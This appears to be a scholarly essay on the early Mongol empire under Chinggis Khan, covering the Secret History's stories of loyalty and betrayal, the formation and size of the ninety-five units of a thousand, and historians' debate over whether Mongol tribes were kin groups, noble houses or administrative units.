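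The American Mongolist Francis Cleaves collected these texts in the 1950s and concluded that the oath took place. Juvaini gives him some support. In the 1250s he already knew of a record of the people who had been with Temüjin at Baljuna, from princes down to grooms, so the Chinese biographers did not invent the honour of having been there. Temüjin probably did make some promise to the leading men who stayed with him, and later families embellished the details. It is harder to explain why the author of the *Secret History*, who liked to include oaths, left this one out, unless he had little interest in the foreigners and low-born Mongols who swore it.

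### The rule against betraying one's lord

The *Secret History* has four main cases in which Temüjin judges his enemies' servants by whether they were loyal to their "rightful lord" (*tus qan*), even when that lord was at war with him.

In about 1201, Naya'a, his father and his brother captured Tarqutai, the Tayichi'ud chief who had once held Temüjin prisoner, and set out to take him to Temüjin (§149). On the way, Naya'a warned the others that Temüjin would execute them for laying hands on their own lord. They let Tarqutai go and told Temüjin they could not go through with it. Temüjin said he would indeed have killed them, praised Naya'a, and later gave him a high command (§220).

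Qadaq Ba'atur was a commander in the Kereyid camp that Temüjin surprised in autumn 1203. When he surrendered, he said he had fought for three days to give Toghril time to escape (§185). Temüjin called him a man fit to be a companion and spared him. But he gave Qadaq and a hundred of his warriors to the widow of Quyildar, a chief who had died of wounds received in Temüjin's service, and their descendants were to serve hers for ever.

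Toghril's son Senggüm fled from the same battle into the desert with his groom, Kököchü, and the groom's wife. When Senggüm dismounted to stalk some wild asses, Kököchü took his horse. The wife protested that Senggüm had fed and clothed him, and told him at least to leave their lord his golden cup so he could scoop up water. Kököchü threw the cup back and rode on. He told Temüjin what he had done, presumably hoping for a reward. Temüjin rewarded the wife and executed Kököchü, asking who could trust such a man (§188).

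Jamuqa's last five companions seized him while they were eating a wild sheep in the mountains. Jamuqa sent Temüjin a message that black crows had caught a duck, and Temüjin executed the five in front of him (§200). In the *Secret History*, Temüjin then offers to renew their friendship, but Jamuqa declines and asks to die without bloodshed. In Rashid al-Din's version, Temüjin hands him to a nephew, who has Jamuqa's limbs cut off.

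The case of Badai and Kishiliq, horse-herders who worked for Altan's younger brother Yeke Cheren, makes the rule seem less firm. In spring 1203 Yeke Cheren came home from a council and told his wife that the allies would surround Temüjin the next morning. Badai overheard him while bringing in the milk, and Kishiliq went to check and found Yeke Cheren's son sharpening arrows. They rode through the night to warn Temüjin (§169). The warning kept him from being caught asleep, but he still lost the battle at Qalaqaljit Elet. After his victory that autumn, Temüjin gave the two men Toghril's golden tent with its drinking vessels and servants, and the right to keep whatever they took in war or in the hunt (§187). That right exempted them from the sharing he had imposed on Altan and Quchar the year before.

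The actions of Badai and Kishiliq can be reconciled with the rule against betraying one's lord. They gave away a plan without laying hands on anyone, whereas Kököchü left his lord to die and Jamuqa's men tied theirs up. Their master had also turned against Temüjin, whom the master's brother had helped to elect khan, so a herder might reasonably have put the khan before his master. But neither argument appears in the *Secret History*, where Temüjin simply thanks the two men for saving his life.

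### Principle, policy or propaganda?

Temüjin lost nothing by applying the rule in any of the four cases. Tarqutai had already gone free when Naya'a arrived, and Toghril had escaped before Qadaq surrendered. Senggüm was wandering in a desert without a horse. Temüjin killed the companions who delivered Jamuqa, but he kept the prisoner. The one time somebody else's disloyalty was very useful to him, he rewarded it lavishly. This looks like policy, because he was taking in thousands of people who had just lost their lords, and he had every reason to show them what he did to servants who changed sides at the wrong moment.

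Temüjin did not necessarily invent the principle. Naya'a foresaw what he would do, and the advice would make no sense if nobody had heard of such a rule. But the author may have written Naya'a's speech long afterwards, when everyone knew the outcome. The executions of Kököchü and of Jamuqa's men come with very similar speeches about men who cannot be anyone's companions, which suggests that the author wanted to teach a lesson. If the book dates from 1252, as Atwood argues, it was written just after Möngke had executed princes' followers for plotting against him.

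Historians who stress personal ties take the stories more or less at face value. Many of them, including Peter Golden and Michal Biran, describe steppe politics as fragile and dependent on a leader's charisma and his bond with his companions. Morris Rossabi, whom Jones cites, says people followed a leader until he died, failed, or broke faith with them. This fits the Je'üriyet well and explains why Temüjin could lose almost everything in the spring of 1203 and win it back by the autumn.

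Munkh-Erdene, in *Rise of the Chinggisid Dynasty*, thinks this reading leaves out the rules. He emphasises *törü*, a word translators render as custom, law or government, which he takes to mean a moral order binding on everyone, including the khan. Temüjin praises Naya'a in §220 for keeping to the "great *törü*". When Toghril receives the complaints Temüjin sent after Qalaqaljit Elet, he confesses that he has cut himself off from *törü*, pricks his finger and sends Temüjin the blood as a pledge (§178). Munkh-Erdene also argues that there were rules for starting a war. Twice men from the enemy side brought Temüjin news of an attack, and he neither checked it nor rewarded them (§§129, 141), although he rewarded Badai and Kishiliq richly. Munkh-Erdene infers that the earlier messengers were heralds with a formal declaration. May is less sure about one of them, Qoridai, who might have been acting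 on his own.

Munkh-Erdene concedes that Temüjin may never have sent those complaints, and that Toghril's remorse may be a later invention. But he argues that nobody would have worked so hard to make Temüjin's takeover look legitimate unless the audience cared about legitimacy. This is a good argument about the audience, but that audience lived in 1228 or 1252, after two decades or more of Chinggis Khan's orders, and might have learned its scruples from him. The idea of a lasting order was older, though. The word *törü* already occurs in Türk inscriptions of the eighth century, and an eleventh-century dictionary records a Turkic proverb that the realm passes away while *törü* remains. This evidence does not show that the order forbade a groom to leave his master.

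The concept of *törü* is also very broad. In the texts that Munkh-Erdene collects, cattle, hens and the devil all have their own *törü*. Almost any decision can be made to fit such a broad norm, and in the Je'üriyet debate both sides appealed to what was right.

Munkh-Erdene is more persuasive on why the empire lasted. Chinggis Khan's descendants kept power longest among the herders, whom the state had sorted into hereditary decimal units under strict regulations. He argues that people born into these units had to serve their commander, whatever they thought of his charisma. This explains the obedience of later generations, but it does little to explain why Bo'orchu followed Chinggis Khan when he could have stayed at home with his father.

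## How were the ninety-five thousands formed?

Most of the men in Chinggis Khan's thousands had once served somebody he defeated. Between 1202 and 1206 he took over one people after another and tried several ways of dealing with them before spreading most of them among units under his own commanders.

### The Tatars and the Kereyid

In 1202 Temüjin beat the Tatars at Dalan Nemürges and called his kinsmen into a tent to decide the prisoners' fate (§154). The Tatars had killed the family's fathers and grandfathers, so the council agreed to kill every male taller than the linchpin of a cart and to share out the rest as slaves. A linchpin holds the wheel on its axle, so only small boys would have been spared. Afterwards, Temüjin's half-brother Belgütei told a Tatar named Yeke Cheren (not Altan's brother, who had the same name) what they had decided. The Tatars barricaded themselves, and Temüjin's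 men took heavy losses storming the position. They lost more men when the killing began, because each Tatar had hidden a knife in his sleeve so that he could kill someone before he died. Temüjin banned Belgütei from family councils and had him settle quarrels outside while the others met.

Some Tatars survived. Temüjin married two of Yeke Cheren's daughters (§155), and Rashid al-Din writes that Qasar, who had a Tatar wife, received a thousand prisoners to execute and hid five hundred of them. A few Tatars later rose to high positions. But the massacre brought Temüjin hardly any soldiers, and a year later he treated the Kereyid differently.

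He had fewer grievances against the Kereyid. Toghril had been his ally for some twenty years, and many of Toghril's men had fought on his side. After his victory in the autumn of 1203, he divided the Kereyid among his followers (§§186–187). One follower, Taqai, received a hundred of the Jirgin, the warriors Toghril had put at the front of his attack at Qalaqaljit Elet. According to the *Secret History*, there were not enough Jirgin to go round. He also gave the Tübegen and the Dongqayid to new masters.

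Temüjin made an exception for Toghril's brother Jaqa Gambu, letting him keep his own people because of two marriages. Temüjin married one of Jaqa Gambu's two daughters and gave the other, Sorqaqtani, to his son Tolui. Jaqa Gambu later broke away, and Jürchedei, the chief of the Uru'ud, captured him by a trick (§208).

These grants did not yet create regiments. Taqai's hundred Jirgin became his people, much as captured horses became his property. If Temüjin had stopped there, he would have led followers with larger followings of their own, roughly as Toghril had.

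### The count of 1204

In the spring of 1204 Alaqush, chief of the Önggüt on the Chinese frontier, sent word to Temüjin that Tayang Khan of the Naiman meant to attack. Temüjin was hunting when the news arrived. Some of his commanders wanted to wait because the horses were thin, but his brother Otchigin and his half-brother Belgütei wanted to ride at once. Temüjin broke off the hunt, camped by the Khalkha river and counted his men (§191). He formed them into thousands, hundreds and tens and appointed a commander for each unit. He also named six stewards and a guard of 150 men.

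The book does not give the result of the count. *The Mongol Army*, a 1943 article in the journal of the Royal Asiatic Society, gives a guess of 50,000 to 60,000 men on each side in the battle that followed, with a small advantage to the Naiman and their allies. In the *Secret History*, however, Dodai, one of the new stewards, said that they were few and tired, and proposed that every man light five fires at night to deceive the Naiman scouts (§193). The author liked his hero to win against the odds, so Dodai's remark does not settle how large the army was. But even if it was half the size given in the article, it had grown about tenfold in a year, from the 2,600 who got away from Qalaqaljit Elet. Most of the newcomers had never fought under Temüjin, and he can hardly have known how many there were until he counted them.

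Temüjin seems to have had no units of ten thousand before 1206. Очиров, in *Состав туменов Мухали и Хасара монгольской армии в 1-й четверти XIII века* (Ochirov, "The make-up of Muqali's and Qasar's tümens in the Mongol army in the first quarter of the 13th century"), notes that the sources never use the word *tümen* for Temüjin's own troops before that year, although some of his commanders already led several units of a thousand at once. He concludes that the *tümen* was new in 1206. This is an argument from silence, but it fits an army that had only recently become large enough to need another level of command.

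### The Merkit

After defeating the Naiman, Temüjin attacked the Merkit in the autumn of 1204. Their chief, Toqto'a, fled west, and Temüjin followed him towards the Altai. The Merkit who had surrendered rebelled at the Mongol base camp, and the servants minding the camp put them down. In the *Secret History*, Temüjin says that he had said to leave them together, yet they had rebelled. He then had them divided up to the last man (§198).

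In the *Secret History*'s order, the episode explains why a khan would break up the peoples he conquered. Rashid al-Din puts the division before the revolt. In his account, a branch of the Merkit submitted and pleaded that they had no horses for the campaign. Temüjin divided them into hundreds, put an officer over them and left them with the baggage, which they then rebelled and plundered. The *Shengwu qinzheng lu*, which draws on the same lost chronicle, gives the same order. If Rashid al-Din is right, breaking up the Merkit did not prevent the revolt and may have provoked it. The two versions might concern different groups of Merkit, but they are so alike that they probably describe one revolt. The *Secret History*'s order is somewhat suspect because it makes a better lesson.

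After the revolt, Toqto'a died in battle on the Irtysh in 1205, his sons fled farther west, and the Merkit disappeared as a power in Mongolia.

### The list of 1206

At the quriltai of 1206 Chinggis Khan announced that he would reward the people who had built the state with him, and made them commanders of thousands (§202). The *Secret History* lists them by name, starting with Mönglik, an old retainer of Chinggis's father, followed by Bo'orchu and Muqali. The list ends with several men who held the title *güregen*, a son-in-law of the khan's family. The total is given as ninety-five thousands of the Mongol people, not counting the people of the forest.

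The list has only 88 names. On the usual reading it still adds up to ninety-five thousands, because three of the sons-in-law led more than one each. Alchi led three thousands of the Onggirad, the people of Chinggis Khan's wife Börte. Butu led two thousands of the Ikires, and Alaqush led five thousands of his Önggüt. That makes ten, and the other 85 men led one each.

The Mongolian is not quite this clear. Ochirov compares two Russian translations of the last lines. In S. A. Kozin's, from 1941, Alaqush has a thousand of his own in addition to the five thousand, making six thousand Önggüt. In the later one, the five thousand come from the Önggüt and the people of the forest together, although the same sentence is supposed to leave the forest people out. Rashid al-Din gives four thousand Önggüt in one place and ten thousand in another. Ochirov does not decide between four and six thousand, and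 suspects that the ten thousand comes from a scribe who took *tümen* literally.

A more serious problem is that at least two of the listed commanders were already dead. Quyildar of the Mangqud died in 1203 of the wounds he received at Qalaqaljit Elet. Chaghan Gö'a had been dead for some fifteen years, since Jamuqa beheaded him after the battle of the thirteen camps (§129). Chinggis Khan rewarded the children of both men in 1206 (§§217–218), so each name may stand for a thousand that an heir commanded. But Quyildar's son Möngke Qalja is also listed separately, and Kozin's numbering counts him as two men. Ochirov doubts that the family had more than one thousand Mangqud in all. One regiment may therefore account for two or three of the ninety-five.

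Quyildar was already dead, so a clerk recording appointments at the quriltai would have had no reason to list him. The author seems to have compiled the list later, from memory or from the claims of leading families, when everyone remembered that Quyildar's people had a thousand and it no longer mattered who had led it first. The number ninety-five could still be correct, since it is an unlikely number to invent and appears again later in the book.

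Some commanders were appointed before their thousands had been formed. Degei, a shepherd, and Güchügür, a carpenter, already appear among the commanders in §202. Chinggis Khan later told Degei to form his thousand from unregistered households (§222). Güchügür did not have enough people, so Chinggis Khan had men collected for him from various units and made Mulqalqu his joint commander (§223). Other commanders brought existing followings with them or received permission to gather their scattered relatives.

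### Shigi Qutuqu's register

Chinggis Khan also told Shigi Qutuqu to divide the subject peoples, both herders ("those who live in felt tents") and settled people (those with wooden doors), among the ruling family (§203). Shigi Qutuqu was to write the divisions and his legal judgments in blue script on white paper and bind them into a book. Nobody was to alter what he had written, then or in any later generation.

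The Mongols had only recently learned to keep such a register. According to the *Yuan shi*, they captured Tayang Khan's seal-keeper, a Uighur called Tata-tonga, in 1204, and Temüjin had him teach the princes to write Mongolian in Uighur letters. A register would have been useful at once, because an entry could settle a dispute when a household ran away to a former lord or two commanders claimed the same camp. Before 1206, the stronger man would have decided the matter. No page of the register survives, however, and the appointment in §203 probably belongs to 1234–35, when Ögedei's officials were counting the population of north China. Chinggis Khan must have kept some record of the grants he made in 1206, but it may have been simpler than the one the *Secret History* describes.

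Juvaini praises the Mongols for doing away with muster rolls and the clerks who kept them. Each commander of ten knew his nine men, each commander of a hundred knew ten commanders of ten, and so on up, so a general who wanted troops only had to ask the men directly under him. This is compatible with the story of the blue register, because a khan could record which households belonged to which lord and still leave the roll-call to junior commanders.

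### What a thousand was

Juvaini, in a passage that Smith quotes, calls the Mongol army "a peasantry in the guise of an army", meaning that the same people fought and paid taxes. Soldiers received no regular pay and brought their own animals, bows and gear. Officers inspected the equipment before a campaign. While a man was away, his wife took over the labour he owed.

Smith estimates that each soldier needed five ponies, which he rode on successive days, and that men of fighting age made up a fifth of the population. A full thousand would therefore have had about 5,000 people and at least 5,000 riding animals. The war ponies were all geldings, so households also had to keep mares for breeding, as well as the sheep they lived on. The Song official Zhao Gong reports that some men led six or seven spare horses, and that men served from the age of fifteen to sixty-one, or roughly fourteen to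 sixty, since the Chinese counted a newborn as one year old. Few families would have had an adult son at home when the regiment rode out.

That many animals needed a great deal of grass, so Chinggis Khan assigned commanders land along with their people. Sorqan Shira, who had once hidden him from the Tayichi'ud, asked to camp freely in the old Merkit country along the Selenga, and Chinggis Khan agreed (§219). The land was available because he had scattered the Merkit. He settled Qorchi, who had prophesied his rise, among the forest people along the Irtysh (§207).

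The ban on changing units made these arrangements permanent. Juvaini reports that a man who left his unit was executed in front of the troops, and that the officer who had taken him in was also punished. The officer's punishment may have mattered more, because steppe lords were used to welcoming newcomers. Under this rule, the Je'üriyet, who moved their tents towards Temüjin before deserting the Tayichi'ud, would have committed a capital crime, and Temüjin could have been punished for giving them kettles. Juvaini does not date the rule, and the *Secret History* does not include it among the decrees of 1206, so it may be a few years later than the thousands.

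### Right, left and centre

Mongols faced south when they gave directions, so the right hand was the west and the left hand the east. In 1206 Chinggis Khan put Bo'orchu in command of the ten thousand of the right, towards the Altai (§205), and Muqali in command of the ten thousand of the left, towards the Khingan mountains on the edge of Manchuria (§206). Naya'a, who had once talked his family out of handing over their lord, received the ten thousand of the centre (§220). Qorchi received a separate command of ten thousand in the north-west. It included three thousand of his own Ba'arin, and he filled up the number with the Adarkin, the Chinos and two of the forest peoples.

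If these commands had ten thousand men each, they took in forty thousand at most, and more than half the army would have had no senior commander. Ochirov thinks there were ten *tümens* in 1206 and that the book leaves out six of the commanders because everybody knew who they were. He suggests they were Chinggis Khan's four sons by Börte and his brothers Qasar and Otchigin. He can point to Qunan, an experienced officer who served under the eldest son, Jochi, and has the title of commander of ten thousand in §210. The reconstruction is weakest for Qasar, who received only four thousand people as his share of the empire, so Ochirov has to add other men's regiments to give him a *tümen*.

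Rashid al-Din has a simpler arrangement. Apart from the family's shares and the khan's own thousand, he puts every thousand in either the right wing under Bo'orchu or the left wing under Muqali. The right has 38,000 men and the left 62,000. "Commander of ten thousand" would then have been a rank, and a wing could have several times that many men. This leaves little for Naya'a to command in the centre, unless he led wing troops on campaign rather than in peacetime.

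The campaigns followed neither scheme very closely. When Chinggis Khan divided his army into three columns against the Jin in 1213, he gave Qasar the left column, with the Onggirad under Alchi and the Uru'ud under Jürchedei, while Muqali was away taking a city in Shandong. For Muqali's command in north China in 1217, Rashid al-Din lists ten thousand Önggüt, four thousand Uru'ud, three thousand Onggirad, two thousand Ikires, two thousand Jalayir from Muqali's own people, a thousand Mangqud and a mixed thousand, for a total of 23,000. The *Shengwu qinzheng lu* has nearly the same list but gives the Mangqud four thousand.

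Ochirov divides these troops into two *tümens*, with nine thousand men for Qasar and ten thousand for Muqali. He gets Muqali's total by reducing the Önggüt from ten thousand to six thousand, partly because that brings the *tümen* to exactly ten thousand. But he also holds that a *tümen* could have fewer than ten thousand men, so Muqali's might just as well have had eight thousand. He argues more convincingly that nearly all these contingents came from eastern peoples who camped near the Jin frontier. Muqali's army of 1217 was the left wing, or a large part of it, moved a few hundred miles south.

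### How many men?

The army's nominal strength in 1206 was 95,000. Smith gives about 105,000 for 1211, when the war with the Jin began, but his other figures do not support this. In a note he adds 20,000 recruits from §§207 and 239 to the ninety-five thousands, which makes 115,000, though he may have meant to add only 10,000. He also writes that the men were a fifth of a population of roughly 700,000, which would make 140,000. The figure of 105,000 is still believable, because at one man in five it implies a population of 525,000, close to the half-million people a census counted in Mongolia in 1918.

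Rashid al-Din puts the army at 129,000 in 1227, the year Chinggis Khan died. This includes the khan's own thousand, 38,000 in the right wing, 62,000 in the left, and 28,000 assigned to members of his family. His sons Jochi, Cha'adai and Ögedei had four thousand each. *The Mongol Army* lists the family's other shares as four thousand for Kölgen, a son by another wife; five thousand for Otchigin; one thousand for Qasar's sons; three thousand for a nephew, Elchigidei; and three thousand for Chinggis Khan's mother. The article also mentions a thousand "supernumeraries", counted by only some historians, who would bring the army to 130,000.

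However, 129,000 is too high for the army of 1206. The left wing includes ten thousand Kitans and ten thousand Jurchen, who came over during the war with the Jin, and the right wing includes four thousand Oirat, a forest people who submitted after the quriltai. Without these the total is 105,000. Smith reached the same figure by another route, but the match may be a coincidence, because Ochirov finds other mistakes in the list. It has nine thousand Ikires instead of the usual three thousand, and it repeats the *Secret History*'s mistake of counting both Quyildar and his son. Correcting the Ikires figure alone lowers the total to 99,000.

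If that is about right, the steppe part of the army hardly grew between 1206 and 1227, and the increase came from outsiders. The Russian historian Vasily Barthold, cited in *The Mongol Army*, estimated that no more than 70,000 Mongols invaded Central Asia in 1219, since many had to stay in the east. His estimate would be plausible if the army had around a hundred thousand men, with some 20,000 of them in China.

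The guard of ten thousand was most likely drawn from the ninety-five thousands rather than added to these totals. In §231 Chinggis Khan speaks of his guards as chosen from these units, and Rashid al-Din lists only the one thousand under the khan himself. Smith assumes that the army already included every able-bodied man, which would leave no one to recruit for another ten thousand. Ochirov, however, counts the guard separately, which would make 105,000 men in 1206. If the guards were drawn evenly, each thousand would have lost about 105 men, so one that began at full strength would have had fewer than 900 left until enough boys came of age to replace them.

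## Were the tribes really broken up?

Chinggis Khan left some peoples whole. The Onggirad, the Ikires and the Önggüt, who made up ten of the army's ninety-five units of a thousand, stayed under the chiefs who had led them before 1206. Elsewhere in the *Secret History*, Jürchedei leads four thousand of his own Uru'ud (§208), and Qorchi keeps his three thousand Ba'arin (§207).

The Uru'ud and Ba'arin figures are hard to fit into the total, because Jürchedei and Qorchi each appear once in the list and so each count for one thousand. Either the army had about a hundred units of a thousand, or the list includes the missing units under other names. Naya'a and his brother Alaq, both Ba'arin, are also on the list, so with Qorchi they could account for the three thousand Ba'arin. Some of the Uru'ud may be listed under other names too. Either way, about seventeen units, somewhat more than a sixth of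 the army, each consisted mainly of one people under its own leaders.

Two other commanders asked to gather their scattered kin. Chinggis Khan invited Önggür, one of his cooks, to name a reward, and Önggür asked to collect his Baya'ud brothers, who he said were scattered among the various peoples. Chinggis Khan agreed and gave him a thousand to command (§213). Narin To'oril made the same request for his Negüs brothers, and Chinggis Khan let him and his descendants govern them for ever (§218). The decimal system did not necessarily scatter either group. The Negüs may have lost touch with one another around 1190, when Jamuqa beheaded their leader, Narin To'oril's father.

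Önggür asked for his Baya'ud "brothers" back, but he was not a Baya'ud on his father's side. His father was an elder brother of Yesügei, which made Önggür Chinggis Khan's first cousin. He had brought some Baya'ud with him when he left Jamuqa's camp for Temüjin's (§120), and the "brothers" were probably his family's old followers. When a Mongol commander spoke of his kin, he could mean people he was used to ruling.

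For most of the other thousands, nobody recorded where the men came from. We know that Temüjin shared out the Kereyid and the Merkit, and that a few commanders, such as the carpenter Güchügür, received men from many different units. The usual claim that Chinggis Khan mixed the tribes together extends these cases to the rest of the army. It may well be right, since the defeated peoples had to be placed somewhere, but the *Secret History* has better evidence of tribes that stayed together than of general mixing.

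### Who stayed together?

Marriage is the obvious explanation for why some tribes stayed together, but it did not protect them all. Alchi, the Onggirad chief, was Börte's brother. Butu of the Ikires married Chinggis Khan's sister and later one of his daughters. Another daughter, Alaqa, went to the Önggüt (§239). Yet Toghril's brother Jaqa Gambu, who had two daughters married into the family, lost his people after he broke away. Dayir Usun, a Merkit chief, brought Temüjin his daughter Qulan in 1204 (§197). She became a favourite wife, but her father's people rebelled and were divided among the Mongols.

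Early loyalty explains the treatment of the Uru'ud, whom Jürchedei led over from Jamuqa to Temüjin soon after the battle of the thirteen camps (§130), but not that of the Onggirad or the Ikires. In 1201 chiefs from both peoples joined the Tatars, the Merkit and the Naiman in making Jamuqa *gür khan*, "universal khan" (§141). Alaqush of the Önggüt seems to have had no dealings with Temüjin before warning him about Tayang Khan in 1204.

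It mattered more whether a chief came over before or after Temüjin had beaten him. In 1203, on the retreat from Qalaqaljit Elet, Temüjin sent Jürchedei to tell the Onggirad camped near the mouth of the Khalkha river to submit, in keeping with their old marriage ties, or fight. They submitted, and Temüjin took nothing from them (§176). So soon after his defeat he was hardly in a position to divide them up, and he kept to the bargain three years later.

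He treated the forest peoples in a similar way after the quriltai. Quduqa, the Oirat chief, had also supported Jamuqa in 1201, but he was the first forest chief to submit, and he guided the Mongol army to the others. Chinggis Khan married a daughter to Quduqa's son (§239), and the four thousand Oirat in Rashid al-Din's army list were under their own leaders. The Tumad, another forest people, ambushed and killed Boro'ul, one of Chinggis Khan's best commanders. After a second expedition defeated them, Chinggis Khan gave a hundred Tumad to Boro'ul's family (§§240–241).

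Geography may also have helped some tribes stay together. The Önggüt lived along the Chinese frontier, the Onggirad and the Ikires in the far east, and the Oirat in the north-western forests. The Kereyid, the Merkit and the Tayichi'ud, by contrast, had held the central grasslands, which Chinggis Khan wanted for his own family and companions. The Uru'ud and the Ba'arin do not fit this pattern, since they were Mongols of the heartland, but they were among his oldest supporters.

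People continued to change lords for a while after 1206. A shaman known as Teb Tenggeri, a son of the Mönglik who heads the list of commanders, drew a large following, including some subjects of Chinggis Khan's brother Otchigin. The shaman's party beat the man Otchigin sent to ask for his people back, and when Otchigin went himself, they made him kneel (§245). Chinggis Khan then let Otchigin have the shaman's back broken. In an earlier article, *Political Order in Pre-Modern Eurasia* (2016), Munkh-Erdene suggests that the ban on leaving one's unit may have come after this quarrel, to prevent such disputes and to stop commanders from gathering too many people and too much wealth.

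### The words *oboq* and *irgen*

How much Chinggis Khan broke up the tribes depends on what they were before him, and that argument centres on two words in the *Secret History*. An *oboq* was a named descent group, and *irgen* meant people or subjects. According to the text, after Temüjin executed the Jürkin leaders, he destroyed the Jürkin *oboq* and made its *irgen* his own (§139). When he defeated the Tayichi'ud, he killed those of Tayichi'ud "bone" down to the children's children and took their *irgen* away with him (§148). Translators have often used "clan" and "tribe" in such passages, which makes them puzzling, because Temüjin could not both wipe out a people and take it over. The passages make sense if the *oboq* was the ruling family and the *irgen* were the herders and servants under it, most of whom were not its relatives.

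The same paragraph explains how the Jürkin began. Qabul Khan chose strong men and good archers from his own people and gave them to his eldest son. Within two generations they were a people with their own name. Rashid al-Din tells a similar story about the Kereyid, whose name he derives from the eight dark-skinned sons of an ancient king. This is folk etymology, but his informants evidently found it natural for a people to take its name from its rulers.

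Subjects could have an *oboq* too, however. The general Jebe, a Besüd, served a Tayichi'ud chief before he joined Temüjin. Sorqan Shira, who also belonged to the Tayichi'ud, was a Suldus. The *Secret History* even gives the Besüd an ancestor, a son of Charaqai Lingqu (§47), which makes them cousins of the Tayichi'ud rulers. Both men kept descent names different from their masters', so ancestry must have mattered to some people outside the ruling families. *Oboq* therefore cannot have meant only "ruling family", though it seems to mean that in §§139 and 148.

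### Tribes first, then a state

Thomas Barfield, Peter Golden and Isenbike Togan, a historian of the Kereyid khanate, hold versions of the conventional view that Chinggis Khan replaced tribes based on real or invented kinship with a state. They think that before him, a successful war leader could unite several tribes into a confederation, but it usually fell apart when he died, and that the new army units ended this pattern.

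We have good evidence that the Mongols cared about descent. The *Secret History* begins with more than twenty generations of ancestors. In §44, relatives drive Jewüredei from the family sacrifice because they suspect that his father was an outsider, and he founds a separate *oboq*, the Je'üriyet. Rashid al-Din writes that every Mongol knew his tribe and lineage, a habit he had otherwise met only among the Arabs. His informants were mostly nobles, but he knew many Mongols and was making a claim about all of them.

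Genealogies are weak evidence that the tribes were kin groups. Most of the detailed family trees belong to leading families and show who was entitled to rule or to attend a sacrifice. They do not show that the herders in a Naiman or Merkit camp were related. The trees may also have changed over time, since a family that had risen in status may have had reason to change the ancestors it claimed. Atwood notes that modern commentators treat the genealogy of the early Mongols as fixed, and so assume that when two sources differ, one must be wrong.

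Scholars have also disagreed over when the tribes ended. Atwood (2015), in *The Administrative Origins of Mongolia's 'Tribal' Vocabulary*, compares their answers. Boris Vladimirtsov, a Soviet scholar whose book on Mongol society influenced most later work, thought that the clan system collapsed during the rise of the empire and gave way to feudalism. Gao Wende, in China, placed a slave society between clans and feudalism. Owen Lattimore believed that true nomads could not develop a state based on territory, and therefore that tribal society lasted until outsiders ruled Mongolia, above all the Qing dynasty from the seventeenth century on. Others have found tribes as late as the revolutions of the twentieth century. If the documents showed when tribal society ended, historians ought to agree on the date to within a few generations. Their dates are centuries apart and seem to depend a good deal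 on each writer's theory of how societies develop.

A 1998 Mongolian historical encyclopedia defines the *owog* (the modern spelling of *oboq*) as a group with a common ancestor and its own elders, banner, pasture, burial ground, assembly and even army. Atwood traces this description to the historian D. Gongor, who cites Vladimirtsov. The definition therefore comes partly from the Soviet theory it appears to confirm, and modern Mongolian reference books do not settle the matter.

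### Noble houses

The anthropologist David Sneath rejected the conventional view in *The Headless State* (2007). He argued that Europeans took the idea of the tribe from their colonies and applied it to the steppe, where noble houses ruled over commoners. In his account, the Kereyid were more like the Habsburgs, a ruling house, than a large family. Such houses could tax, judge and raise armies whether or not they had a khan above them, which is why he called the state headless.

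The passages about the Jürkin and the Tayichi'ud fit Sneath's argument very well, as does Önggür's claim on the Baya'ud. Later Mongols called nobles "white bone" and commoners "black bone", which does not suggest that they saw themselves as one family. Sneath also cited the law code of 1640, which Mongol and Oirat princes agreed on when they had no common overlord, as evidence that nobles could maintain a legal order without a khan.

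Munkh-Erdene accepts much of Sneath's criticism of "tribes" but objects that Sneath does not explain where the noble houses came from, or how they came to the idea of forming a single state. Munkh-Erdene also thinks 1640 was unusual. The last Mongol great khan, Ligdan, had died in 1634, and the Manchu ruler Hong Taiji had claimed authority over all the Mongols since 1636 but could not yet enforce it. In Munkh-Erdene's view the princes were dismantling a monarchy, much as the Peace of Westphalia did to the Holy Roman Empire eight years later. This is a fair point, but Sneath could reply that the Mongolia of 1200 was in a similar position, 75 years after the fall of the Liao. The question of origins is more damaging to Sneath's argument, because if noble houses ruled the steppe in 1200, something must have brought them to power.

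Golden also objected that Sneath had read the administrative meaning of the Mongolian word *aimag* back into early history. The word can mean "tribe" or "clan", but it is also the name of an administrative unit, as it is today for the provinces of Mongolia. Golden wrote that Sneath's account would require states to have first created units that then turned into tribes, which he found "more than unlikely".

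### Communities that governments made

Atwood tested Golden's objection by looking up the word's medieval form, *ayimaq*, which occurs only twice in the *Secret History*. In §262 it is one of three words in a phrase for the foreign peoples Sübe'etei went to attack, from the Qangli to the Hungarians. The other occurrence is in §156, after the massacre of the Tatars. Temüjin was sitting outside with his two new Tatar wives when one of them, Yesüi, sighed deeply. He became suspicious and ordered everyone present to stand with his own *ayimaq*. One young man, Yesüi's former husband, was left over. He explained that he had thought nobody would notice him in the crowd, and Temüjin had him beheaded.

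Translators have generally taken *ayimaq* here to mean tribe or clan. Atwood points out that the order only requires each man to belong to one group and know which. A tribe would fit, but so would a military unit or the servants of a particular lord, and the scene looks like a gathering of Temüjin's court. Other Mongolian texts of the period apply the word to palace ladies, guards, demons, dragons, bees and ants. The word seems to have meant "group" or "section", often one that somebody had sorted people into. Qubilai and his successors, who ruled China as the Yuan dynasty, sent edicts to "the elders of every *ayimaq*" along with army officers, city overseers and passing envoys. The Mongolist Nicholas Poppe thought *ayimaq* in these edicts meant a rural subdivision.

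This is a strong answer to Golden's argument based on the word, but it is weaker as an argument about society, because people can belong to tribes without having a general term for them. The *Secret History* did not need one, since it could refer to "the Merkit" or "the Tatars" by name. It also uses *oboq* and "bone", both of which refer to descent.

Atwood argues that the basic unit of Mongol society was a closed local community under a noble, which depended on the state to work properly. The thousands of Chinggis Khan's empire, the districts of the sixteenth century and the banners of the Qing were all communities of this kind. Each had its own land, and its people could not leave freely. On this view, Chinggis Khan reorganised the units of local government, but he did not replace kinship with territory or turn a tribal people into a state society overnight.

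Atwood has plenty of evidence for this pattern, but it dates from 1225 onwards. Munkh-Erdene notes that a supporter of the conventional view could object that Atwood has proved his case only for periods when everyone agrees there was a state. The dispute is about the decades before 1206, for which the best evidence is indirect. Chinese writers of the Liao period applied the words translated as "tribe" to groups without lasting kinship organisation. They also associated long family lines with a strong state, whereas European theorists assumed that a state had to break such lines down.

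### Old divisions under new names

Munkh-Erdene tries to fill this gap with the divisions the Liao had sorted their herders into. After the dynasty fell, he argues, the hereditary commanders became independent lords and their divisions became the "tribes" of 1200. On this account, Chinggis Khan broke up one set of government units to make another, rather than destroying a tribal order. The names of the old units survived as labels for groups that no longer had their own rulers. The Qing did the same to the Mongols in the seventeenth century. This is roughly the sequence that Golden found incredible.

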